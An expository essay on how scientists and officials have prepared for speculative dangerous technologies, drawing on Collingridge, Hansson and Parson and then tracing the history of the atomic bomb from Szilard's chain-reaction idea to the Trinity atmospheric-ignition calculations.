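# Preparing for dangerous technologies before they exist

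## Why it is hard to prepare for something that may never exist

A speculative technology is one that nobody has built and whose feasibility, date or effects informed people seriously dispute. The atomic bomb was a speculative technology in 1933. Current examples include a quantum computer big enough to break today's encryption and a bacterium whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Scientists and officials have sometimes had to decide what to do about such a technology while still arguing over whether it could exist. They risked being too late if they waited, and wasting years of work and losing a good deal of credibility if they prepared for something that never came.

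Ordinary safety methods are not much use before a technology exists, because risk analysts estimate the odds of fairly well-defined events, such as an accidental explosion or a cancer from a particular chemical. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) separates three situations. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but lack usable probabilities. Under great uncertainty, they may not even know what their options are, what could follow from each, which experts to trust, or how much they would mind a given result. Technologies that do not exist yet mostly fall under great uncertainty, as do their promised benefits, though Hansson notes that enthusiasts and critics each tend to see the uncertainty only in the other side's predictions.

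### Four questions

People who argue about a speculative technology are usually arguing about four things at once: whether anyone can build it, when, how bad it would be, and whether acting now would help.

Whether a dangerous technology is possible, how soon it might arrive, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it now are separate questions. A physicist who says "fifty years at least" has given a date, but listeners may well hear "never". A danger can be real and fairly near while nobody can do anything useful about it, because nobody knows what the device will look like. People may also need to start work this year on a threat that is decades off, if the preparation will take decades too.

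The questions also call for different kinds of expertise. An engineer can say a lot about feasibility (though the reasoning behind a confident answer may itself be wrong, which is the problem of argument error), but may have no special insight into how society will react. Beckstead and Ord faced this problem in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) when they reviewed AI researchers' views on the long-term dangers of their field. A 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited researchers, of whom 29 replied, asked separately when advanced AI would arrive and how it would affect humanity. On the second question, the median respondent gave an 8% chance to "extremely bad". A 2009 panel of about 20 leading figures was sceptical of radical outcomes altogether. Beckstead and Ord had limited confidence in either source, partly because building AI systems and forecasting their social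 consequences are different skills.

According to the panel's report, its members doubted the danger but still thought it worth doing more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, without first settling whether the threat was real.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why timing is difficult in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that a technology is easy to steer early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. Genus and Stirling quote the other half of his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

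In 1899 Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric ones and 936 that ran on gasoline, according to *Locked into the car* (Nic Raghnaill, 2014). A government could probably have tipped that market with little effort, but it had no reason to, since cars were toys for the rich. By July 1908 Britain had roughly 100,000 cars and motorcycles, and the House of Lords was debating the dust they threw up. Lord Willoughby proposed banning the horn, so that drivers would have to slow down, and dismissed tarred roads as impracticable (Hansard, 1908). Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, replied that drastic legislation would hit a large number of workers and a large amount of capital. So the industry had defenders decades before scientists worked out, in the 1950s, how exhaust fumes make smog. By then the roads, filling stations, repair shops and car parks were in place, and smog was a harder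 problem than dust had been.

Collingridge thought control was still possible if people made decisions they could correct. He wanted them to keep several technical options open, prefer many small units to a few giant ones, avoid heavy fixed costs, and keep looking for mistakes after choosing. This advice is sensible but has limits. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, suggest that anyone who took his criteria seriously might end up developing no new technologies at all, and they criticize him for being vague about what counts as "early" and "late". Learning from mistakes also works only if people can survive the first one. They can survive a badly chosen power station, but may not survive an organism that spreads.

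In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written around 2016, the legal scholar Edward Parson reworked Collingridge's dilemma by considering knowledge and control separately. Collingridge had treated control as falling over time while knowledge rises. Parson's knowledge conditions cover whether people understand a harm, what causes it and what would reduce it. His control conditions cover whether anyone has the technical skill, legal authority and political support to act. Either set of conditions can be good or bad at any point in a technology's life, and the mix varies a lot from case to case.

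Some risks are easier to manage than Collingridge implies. A new factory process may emit familiar pollutants; as Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Disasters involving nuclear reactors and airliners are rare and complicated, so knowledge of them is poor, but they are easier to control because a fairly small number of competent organisations run the systems, engineers can build in many layers of backup, and no political party favours accidents. Dangers from scientific research are the extreme case. Nobody could calculate the chance that early genetic engineering or a new particle collider would end in catastrophe, but public funders could attach conditions to the work, and the researchers were few enough to debate the risks among themselves.

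Other risks are harder to prepare for. Sometimes scientists discover a new way for an established product to do harm, as they did in the 1970s with the refrigerant gases that destroy ozone. Sometimes the harm depends mostly on how people respond. For instance, the prospect of cheap climate engineering might weaken the will to cut emissions. Sometimes one name covers a loose group of methods, so a rule based on that name regulates the wrong things or is easy to evade. Parson puts nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence in this last group.

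For a speculative technology, this is more useful than the original dilemma because it gives people something to check. Knowledge will be poor whatever they do. Control might be surprisingly good, at least for a while, if the work needs a rare machine or a public grant, but it can also be lost. Parson's example is the gene-editing kit, which hobbyists could already buy for about $200 when he wrote. He recommends accepting some controls earlier, on weaker evidence, and designing them so that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. He admits that this would shift authority from elected bodies towards experts.

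### Arguing from what might happen

Acting on weaker evidence raises the worry that the evidence may be too weak. Much of the debate about unbuilt technologies rests on what Hansson calls mere-possibility arguments. People argue that nobody should develop a technology because it could lead to a terrible result, or that everyone should develop it because it could lead to a wonderful one.

The mere possibility of harm can be a good reason not to act. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his own head and means to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to think the gun is loaded, but "you never know" is still a good reason to stop, partly because the visitor loses nothing by stopping. However, anyone can produce such arguments without limit, because almost any action could, through some chain of events, start a war. People therefore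 tend to consider only the possibilities that someone has already raised, or to pick the ones that suit them.

Hansson offers two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, one fear is that nanotechnology will produce insect-sized flying robots that armies will use to attack. But the same robots could also gather intelligence, and war may become less likely if rival states can see what the other is doing. A critic can then argue more specifically that terrorists could use the robots too, and someone else can reply that robots could also find terrorists. Hansson leaves the dispute open, which seems right, since the exercise is valuable because it makes each side say something more specific than "it could happen".

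The test of alternative causes is whether the harm is just as likely without the technology. Critics warned, for example, of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and those without. Similar divides already exist in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any useful invention might add another. The complaint may be fair about innovation in general, but it gives no particular reason to stop nanotechnology.

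These tests have limits. Hansson points out that when two possibilities balance, the original argument fails, but that is not a reason to go ahead. The tests also depend on judging whether one outcome is "not less plausible" than another, and people who disagree about the technology will often disagree about that too. He suggests some further signs that a possibility deserves attention: it is new, it has no natural limit in space or time, or it interferes with a complex system in balance. A self-spreading organism could show all three.

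The mere possibility of danger can justify studying a technology much more easily than banning it. Beckstead and Ord, for example, start from the fact that nobody could rule out a serious risk from AI, and conclude that governments should investigate and keep watch.

### Precaution and anticipation

The term "precautionary principle" is used for at least two different rules about acting before the evidence is complete. Under the weak form, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development contains a version of this rule. The main objection is that it gives governments very little guidance. Hardly anyone thinks they should wait for certainty, and the weak form doesn't help them choose which of the many possible disasters to prepare for or decide how much to spend on one.

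The strong form of the precautionary principle says that nobody may go ahead with a technology until they have shown it to be safe. This gives an answer, but often a bad one. No one can show that a device is safe before it exists, so the rule nearly bans anything new. It also leaves out the harms of stopping. Hansson's example is a tiny device that carries drugs to a diseased organ. It might prove toxic after years of use, but it might also cure people whom current treatments don't help.

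Precaution and ordinary risk management may differ less in practice than the rhetoric suggests. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews explains that both draw on the same kind of risk assessment. Precautionary regulators use it to decide whether to allow an innovation at all, while risk managers use it to decide how far and under what conditions to allow it. Some critics see no real difference. Andrews thinks societies need both, and gives the Amish as an example. They deliberate at length before letting a new technology into the community, but handle the risk of a failed crop much as other farmers would.

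Anticipatory governance is an attempt to prepare for emerging technologies without first predicting what the future holds. David Guston's article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* describes it as a capacity spread through society "to manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible", and divides it into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means thinking through several plausible futures, whereas a forecaster would pick one and date it. Engagement means involving the public, and integration means raising questions about society in the laboratory while the research is still under way.

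Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, describes anticipation as a preparedness based on knowledge of what may come, but that knowledge is missing. He is also a leading critic of ethicists who treat imagined technologies as if they were on their way. Genus and Stirling relay a more practical complaint, that public discussions often remain marginal while funders and firms make the real commitments earlier and elsewhere.

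### What people can do early

Someone who takes a speculative danger seriously has more choices than shouting or keeping quiet. The steps below run roughly from cheapest to costliest.

| Step | What it involves | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private calculation | One or two people work out whether the thing is possible | Nobody else checks the sums |
| Warning an official | A scientist takes the result to someone with money or authority | The official may not understand it |
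| Withholding publication | Researchers keep a finding out of the journals | A single dissenter can publish |
| Scientific assessment | A panel reviews the evidence and reports | Its members may share a blind spot |
| Funding rule | A funder attaches conditions to its grants | Private and foreign laboratories may ignore it |
| Moratorium | Researchers halt a line of work for a fixed time or until they meet stated conditions | It delays benefits and needs wide agreement |
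| Standard | Engineers agree on a safer design or method | Users can take years to adopt it |
| Standing authority | A permanent body makes, enforces and revises rules | It needs money and staff, perhaps long before it has work |
| Treaty | States bind themselves and one another | States negotiate slowly and may cheat or leave |

The order is only approximate. A short moratorium can cost less than a standard that makes a whole industry replace its equipment. Collingridge would have looked for steps that are easy to reverse, but some inexpensive steps are not. Researchers who withhold a paper can publish it the next year, but they cannot recall it once it is out. A warning is also hard to undo, because an official who hears that a terrible weapon is possible may decide to build it.

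In each of the cases that follow, from the atomic bomb to advanced AI, the same four things matter: how people judged whether the technology was possible, what they did first, what institution they built, and how it turned out. The outcome is often the hardest to interpret. When researchers paused early genetic engineering, assessed the danger and then carried on, the feared catastrophe did not happen. Parson counts this as a success, but he concedes that the assessment may have been a kind of ritual and that everyone may have just been lucky.

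## The atomic bomb from idea to official programme, 1933 to 1941

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting of British scientists that talk of getting power from atoms was "moonshine". By the end of 1941 the American government had started to take the atomic bomb seriously. In those eight years, a few physicists worked out that such a weapon might be possible and then had to decide whom to tell.

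Rutherford had good reasons for his scorn. Physicists had known for thirty years that atoms hold enormous energy, but nobody had a practical method for releasing it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects a long run of speculation about doing so. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would light bicycle lamps. In 1922 the British physicist Francis Aston reckoned that the hydrogen in a pint of water, turned into helium, could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. The year before the moonshine remark, two of Rutherford's colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released.

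It isn't clear how much Rutherford meant to rule out. Badash and colleagues quote him as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal", but according to a biography cited in the notes to the physicist Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), he doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy on a useful scale. The second warning is much broader, and newspaper readers could hardly have known which one he meant.

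### A patent on an unknown process

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London and was still thinking about it when he stopped at a red light. He recalled that as the light changed, he saw how neutrons might release the energy. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. After seventy doublings, one neutron would become about 10²¹. Physicists call this a chain reaction, and it would sustain itself in a large enough lump of the right material.

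Leo Szilard saw the military use of a nuclear chain reaction because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. But he didn't know which element to use. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists were working with a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He wanted to hire somebody to test all ninety-two elements, but nobody would pay for it. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he might have more luck with such fantastic ideas in Russia. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried and failed to raise the £2,000 Szilard needed.

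In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent as a way to keep his ideas secret. A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the government, which could then seal it. The War Office let him explain his ideas at its research department in September 1935. Coombes (1935), the director of artillery, then wrote that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret", so Szilard tried the navy. After he warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, according to *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by the research group AI Impacts.

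The War Office's answer was more reasonable than it looks. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian told the researcher Katja Grace that the patent assumed a nuclear process nobody knew to exist. Szilard imagined that a neutron would make an atom radioactive and that the atom would then give off another neutron, or perhaps two. He wasn't thinking of nuclei splitting in half. Some of his schemes relied on clumps of neutrons that are not stable, and he had no experiments to support his ideas. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable.

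Still, the Admiralty gave up very little by locking the document away, much like Hansson's visitor putting down the pistol. Paying for research would have needed a stronger case, and the Admiralty didn't fund any. Wellerstein thinks Szilard really wanted the patent to bring official interest and money, though Szilard always gave secrecy as the reason.

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart describes a wider plan that Szilard proposed in 1935. Nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilard expected that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", the dilemma that Collingridge described 45 years later. British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents,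 and disliked secrecy on principle.

By 21 December 1938 Szilard had given up on finding a suitable element, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

### Two ways to be conservative

That same month the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium breaks into large pieces when a neutron strikes it. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, two physicists in exile from the Nazis, worked out the basic theory of this process, which they called fission. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and telegraphed the Admiralty to keep his patent alive.

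Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. After Hahn published and news of fission spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Szilard's secret had lasted five years mostly because nobody else was interested.

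Szilard wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot-Curie at once and ask them to say nothing, but a fever kept him in bed for a week or more. His friend Isidor Rabi passed on the warning to Fermi, who had recently arrived in New York as a refugee from Fascist Italy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant, Fermi said that there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked for a number, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

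Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being conservative. Fermi meant what scientists usually mean, which is playing down a dramatic result until the evidence is overwhelming. Szilard's sense was closer to what a safety engineer might mean, assuming that the dangerous thing will happen and taking precautions. Ord points out that the two habits conflict whenever a result would be both surprising and harmful. He heard the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers and safety specialists each called their own assumption about the speed of progress the conservative one.

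Fermi and Szilard could have agreed on the probability of a chain reaction and still disagreed about whether to publish. At 10 per cent, holding back some physics papers was worthwhile if a tenth of the harm from alerting Germany outweighed the harm from holding them back. Fermi thought a bomb was a long way off, so he may have considered the harm from alerting Germany quite small. He considered the harm from secrecy large because he regarded open publication as basic to scientific morality.

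### The vote and the unilateralist's curse

A chain reaction in uranium was possible only if fission released new neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University. Fermi's group got the same result by another method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia.

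A few days later Szilard, Fermi and the physicist Edward Teller met in Washington to decide whether to publish the papers. Szilard and Teller opposed publication, while Fermi favoured it. After a long argument Fermi said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, and he arranged for a delay.

Ord uses this vote to explain the unilateralist's curse, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues described and named. When any one party can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose that five laboratories hold the same result, that publishing it would do harm, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. If each decides for itself, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten laboratories it is 65 per cent, even if none of them is reckless.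 If the five vote and follow the majority, the result is published only if at least three make the same mistake, and the chance drops below 1 per cent.

Real mistakes aren't independent. Nuclear physicists in 1939 read the same journals, and most believed a bomb would need tons of uranium, so a vote would have helped less than the arithmetic suggests. It would have helped only if everyone who could publish had taken part, and Joliot-Curie, in Paris, had not.

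Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February to explain the danger and say that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to him, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. After several weeks without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of secrecy. They reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons.

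Szilard's friends made a formal proposal on 31 March. Laboratories would send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, editors would withhold them, and physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, as did the Danish theorist Niels Bohr, despite his doubts. Weart gives several reasons why the French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of science. He and his colleagues thought that industrial power was much closer than bombs, and they needed published discoveries to get money for it. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they could see, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also believed, wrongly, that an American news agency had already revealed the main finding.

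This was only partly the unilateralist's curse, which in its pure form involves parties who want the same thing and differ only in their estimates of whether acting would do good. The French were also competing to publish first, and even a physicist who thought silence best for the world might have published if he expected somebody else to do it before him. Szilard's rule about recording priority addressed that worry reasonably well, but the French had no particular reason to trust it. Weart suggests that they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

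The American group also abandoned secrecy. Fermi saw no point in it after the first French report was published, and the decision passed to George Pegram, the head of the Columbia physics department. Pegram chose to publish, partly because Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois who already knew the results. But Szilard had told that physicist in confidence, and the physicist had kept the secret from outsiders. He talked to Rabi because Rabi belonged to the Columbia group.

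On 22 April Joliot-Curie's team reported between three and four new neutrons for each fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so their result made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany two separate groups of scientists wrote to the authorities, and the war office set up a secret project. The paper may also have stirred Soviet physicists. Weart judges that the campaign came "within an inch of success" but failed disastrously.

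### What the second attempt held back

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. America was still neutral, and its journals still published fission research. Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it.

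That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and they found that graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, but he withheld it after Pegram, who had chosen openness a year earlier, asked him to. German physicists later made their own measurement, got it wrong, and gave up on graphite. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

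In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had not noticed plutonium's great advantage, that chemists can separate it from uranium fairly easily, but Szilard did and persuaded him to hold the paper back. On 15 June two Berkeley physicists who hadn't made the connection published the first step of the same process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the physicist Gregory Breit then wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee review uranium papers before publication. Within weeks the committee was censoring American fission research, with no government involvement.

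It is hard to say how much this silence kept from Germany. Weart thinks that publishing the graphite value might have changed the course of the war. Ord also thinks the silence probably pushed the Germans towards heavy water, but he notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate value for graphite in a prominent journal in 1940 and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. German physicists worked out that plutonium could be used in a bomb by July 1940, two months after Turner. The Soviets did not have the idea until their spies supplied it in 1943, so silence about plutonium delayed the Soviet Union, which later became a rival, more than Germany, its intended target.

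According to Ord, Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that the names of well-known physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals, and realised from this silence that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this.

### How much uranium, and how much money

Even people who accepted that a chain reaction was possible could reasonably doubt that a bomb could be built. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the useful form. The two are chemically identical, so separating them takes a huge industrial effort. The cost of a bomb therefore depended on how much uranium-235 it needed and how much each kilogram cost to separate, and in 1939 nobody knew either. Bohr said that enough could never be separated without turning the United States into one huge factory.

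Ord has collected the main early estimates and compared them with the outcome. Yields are in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

| Source of the figure | Uranium | Yield | Plant | Running cost per bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, Paris, May 1939 | 44 tons, or 13 with a neutron reflector | – | – | – |
| Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Britain, early 1940 | "a pound or two"; 5 kg in the bomb they proposed | Several thousand tons of dynamite | – | – |
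| MAUD report, Britain, July 1941 | 10 kg | 3.6 kilotons | $20 million, for ten bombs a year | $1.4 million |
| Hiroshima bomb, August 1945 | 64 kg, enriched to 80% uranium-235 | About 13 kilotons | At least $870 million | About $97 million |

The drop from Perrin's 44 tons to a pound or two may mostly reflect a change of material rather than an error by Perrin. Ord presents Perrin's figure as one for uranium-235. According to Weart, though, nobody at that point had seriously considered isolating much uranium-235, and physicists pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium. If Perrin did too, most of the gap comes from the change of material. It is a common error to treat a correct calculation for the device everyone has in mind as if it also applied to a device nobody has thought of yet.

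In February 1940, Frisch, by then in Britain, and Peierls, a fellow refugee, thought of a bomb that would use fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. A bomb that used slow neutrons would heat up and push itself apart before much of the uranium had split. The American programme missed the idea of using fast neutrons for two years, until the British explained it.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of a pound or two of uranium-235 was too low, just as Perrin's estimate of tons of uranium was too high. By 1941 the MAUD committee, which the British government had set up in response to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, had much closer estimates that were good enough for planning. It expected a bomb to need 10 kg. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much, but that was more than twice what its design strictly needed. MAUD also predicted a yield of 0.36 kilotons per kilogram of uranium-235, and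 the real bomb gave about 0.25.

The MAUD committee greatly underestimated the cost. The American plants cost more than 40 times its figure, and its estimate of the running cost per bomb was about 70 times too low. Part of the second error arose because each bomb used more uranium than the committee expected, but even its estimate per kilogram was too low by a factor of more than ten. Cost forecasts improved somewhat with experience. Wellerstein told Grace that in late 1942 the science administrator Vannevar Bush expected to spend $400 million and to start producing bombs around the turn of 1945. The project cost $2 billion, five times as much, and had its first bomb in July 1945. Wellerstein treats the good guess about timing as something of a coincidence, because the work did not go as Bush had planned.

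Before anyone had found the right design, experts tended to think the bomb impossible or absurdly large. Once they had the design, they got the physics roughly right but badly underestimated the engineering. Small groups of theorists can work out how a nucleus behaves, but they have no special knowledge of what it costs to build and run some of the world's largest factories. The low cost estimate may have helped, since a committee that asked for a billion dollars in 1941 might have got nothing, though nobody can test that. When Bohr saw the size of the American project, he joked that he had been right to say the bomb would require turning the country into a factory. The project's spending peaked at about 0.4 per cent of national output.

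Ord concludes that a flat dismissal by a famous scientist is much weaker evidence than people suppose. That seems fair for Rutherford, who still called atomic power "moonshine" when he died in 1937. But people are more likely to remember dismissals that turned out wrong than correct ones, such as the chemist's doubts about the radium bicycle lamp. A dismissal is probably stronger evidence when the expert can name the physical law that stands in the way than when he only means that nobody has found a method.

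### A letter that did little and a report that did a lot

In July 1939 Szilard began to worry that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He went to Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians, and after some discussion they decided to write to President Roosevelt. Szilard drafted the letter, Einstein signed it on 2 August, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it in October. Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

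The committee met that month and promised a few thousand dollars for graphite. The money arrived the following spring, and in the meantime nobody in the United States experimented on a chain reaction in natural uranium. When Szilard asked for a system of secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Frisch and Peierls got a quicker answer from Britain. Their memorandum argued that no shelter would protect people against an atomic bomb, so the best defence against a German one was the threat to retaliate in kind. Britain should therefore start work even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack. Frisch later explained that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. The memorandum led the British government to start a programme to build the bomb.

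The MAUD committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though the job was too big for Britain in wartime. The British sent the committee's report to Washington and heard nothing. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why, and learned that Briggs had filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence what was in it, and they pressed the case until they persuaded Bush. Bush took fission research away from Briggs's committee and sped it up. The army took over in 1942. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before September 1942, and more than a hundred times that in the next three.

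In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy working as private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. The Soviets therefore had it about as early as the American scientists did, and perhaps slightly earlier.

The British report came two years after Einstein's letter, when the war looked worse, and that surely helped it succeed where the letter had not. It was also more specific. Einstein had warned that a bomb might be possible, and a sensible official could respond to that by setting up a committee and waiting. The British report gave an amount of uranium, a method and a price. By about 1941 the American view had been that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were too hard to justify the effort. The British figures, including those that were wrong by a factor of 40, directly addressed that doubt.

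Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists also advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want American scientists to do the same. He left policy to a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the physicists to work only on making the bomb. Ord calls this a large mistake, because some of the most careful thinking about the bomb's consequences came from scientists, including Bohr's later plan to tell the Soviets about it.

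### Did the early efforts help?

Grace studied Szilard's work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI, because people often cite him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her findings, gives him full credit for predicting the chain reaction, the power of the bomb and its importance in a war with Germany. It judges his actions less favourably. The patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. The secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (averaged over the ways events could have gone), but the Germans fell so far behind for other reasons that it may not have mattered. The Einstein letter led to the Briggs committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

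Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the letter changed the date of the bomb much at all. Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual version, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein points out that the navy was already looking into uranium, and he expects that some other part of the government would have formed a similar committee. He allows that the existing committee may have kept a few scientists from drifting into other war work. In his view, popular writers like Szilard and Einstein because they make a good story, but the person who mattered was Bush, who had the power to turn a small investigation into a production programme. Ord gives Szilard the largest part in getting the government involved and lists Bush among the people who delayed the work. Both can be right about Bush if he was an obstacle until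 he heard the British case and a driving force afterwards.

Ord concludes that the atomic scientists saw the big issues early and tried very hard to do good, while "not obviously creating good effects overall". He thinks it was reasonable for them to race Germany, given what they knew. The Germans had started sooner, had the industry to build a bomb, and spent more on their V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. But the German bomb effort lost priority in 1942, and the work meant to forestall Hitler also gave Soviet spies a great deal to copy. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

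Secrecy was the part of Szilard's work that lasted. Wellerstein regards it as Szilard's most important contribution, because it got physicists thinking about security and into the habit of reviewing papers before publication. Individual restraint gave way to Breit's committee, then to civilian government secrecy and, by 1943, to military secrecy. The people who introduced the secrecy expected it to be temporary. It also meant that in 1942, when some of the bomb's designers began to worry that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, nobody outside the project could check their calculations.

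## Could the first bomb test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs, and Edward Teller asked them what an atomic explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. The explosion would be hotter than any previous event on Earth. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and each fusion released enough energy to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. The only full test of this idea was to explode a bomb, so the physicists had to rule out the danger by calculation first.

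Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lake in Michigan. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. When the first bomb test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

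### Heating against cooling

Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so two nitrogen nuclei fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. When they fuse, they can form magnesium and a fast helium nucleus and release up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) of energy. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and most of those X-rays escape through the surrounding air. A fire could therefore spread only if fusion heated each new region faster than the X-rays cooled it.

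Teller worked with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin to compare in detail how fast the burning air would produce energy and how fast it would lose it. Bethe remembered Konopinski working on this during the war, but the public version dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity, and stayed secret until the 1970s. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire goes out. Because they had no measurements, they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that every reaction would yield the full 17.7 MeV. The calculated losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

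How far the energy losses exceeded the gains depended on the temperature, which physicists also express in MeV (1 MeV is about 12 billion degrees). The project's official technical history gives a safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, of 60 at 3 MeV. That was about 100 times hotter than the temperature at which a hydrogen bomb's reaction starts, and a fission bomb is cooler still. Near 10 MeV, however, the losses were only about twice the gains, which the three physicists called disquieting. They calculated that to reach that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one before giving up their energy. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium. In such a large fireball, X-rays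 would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller sounded less sure at the end of their report. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but admitted that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They wanted more work on the subject because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

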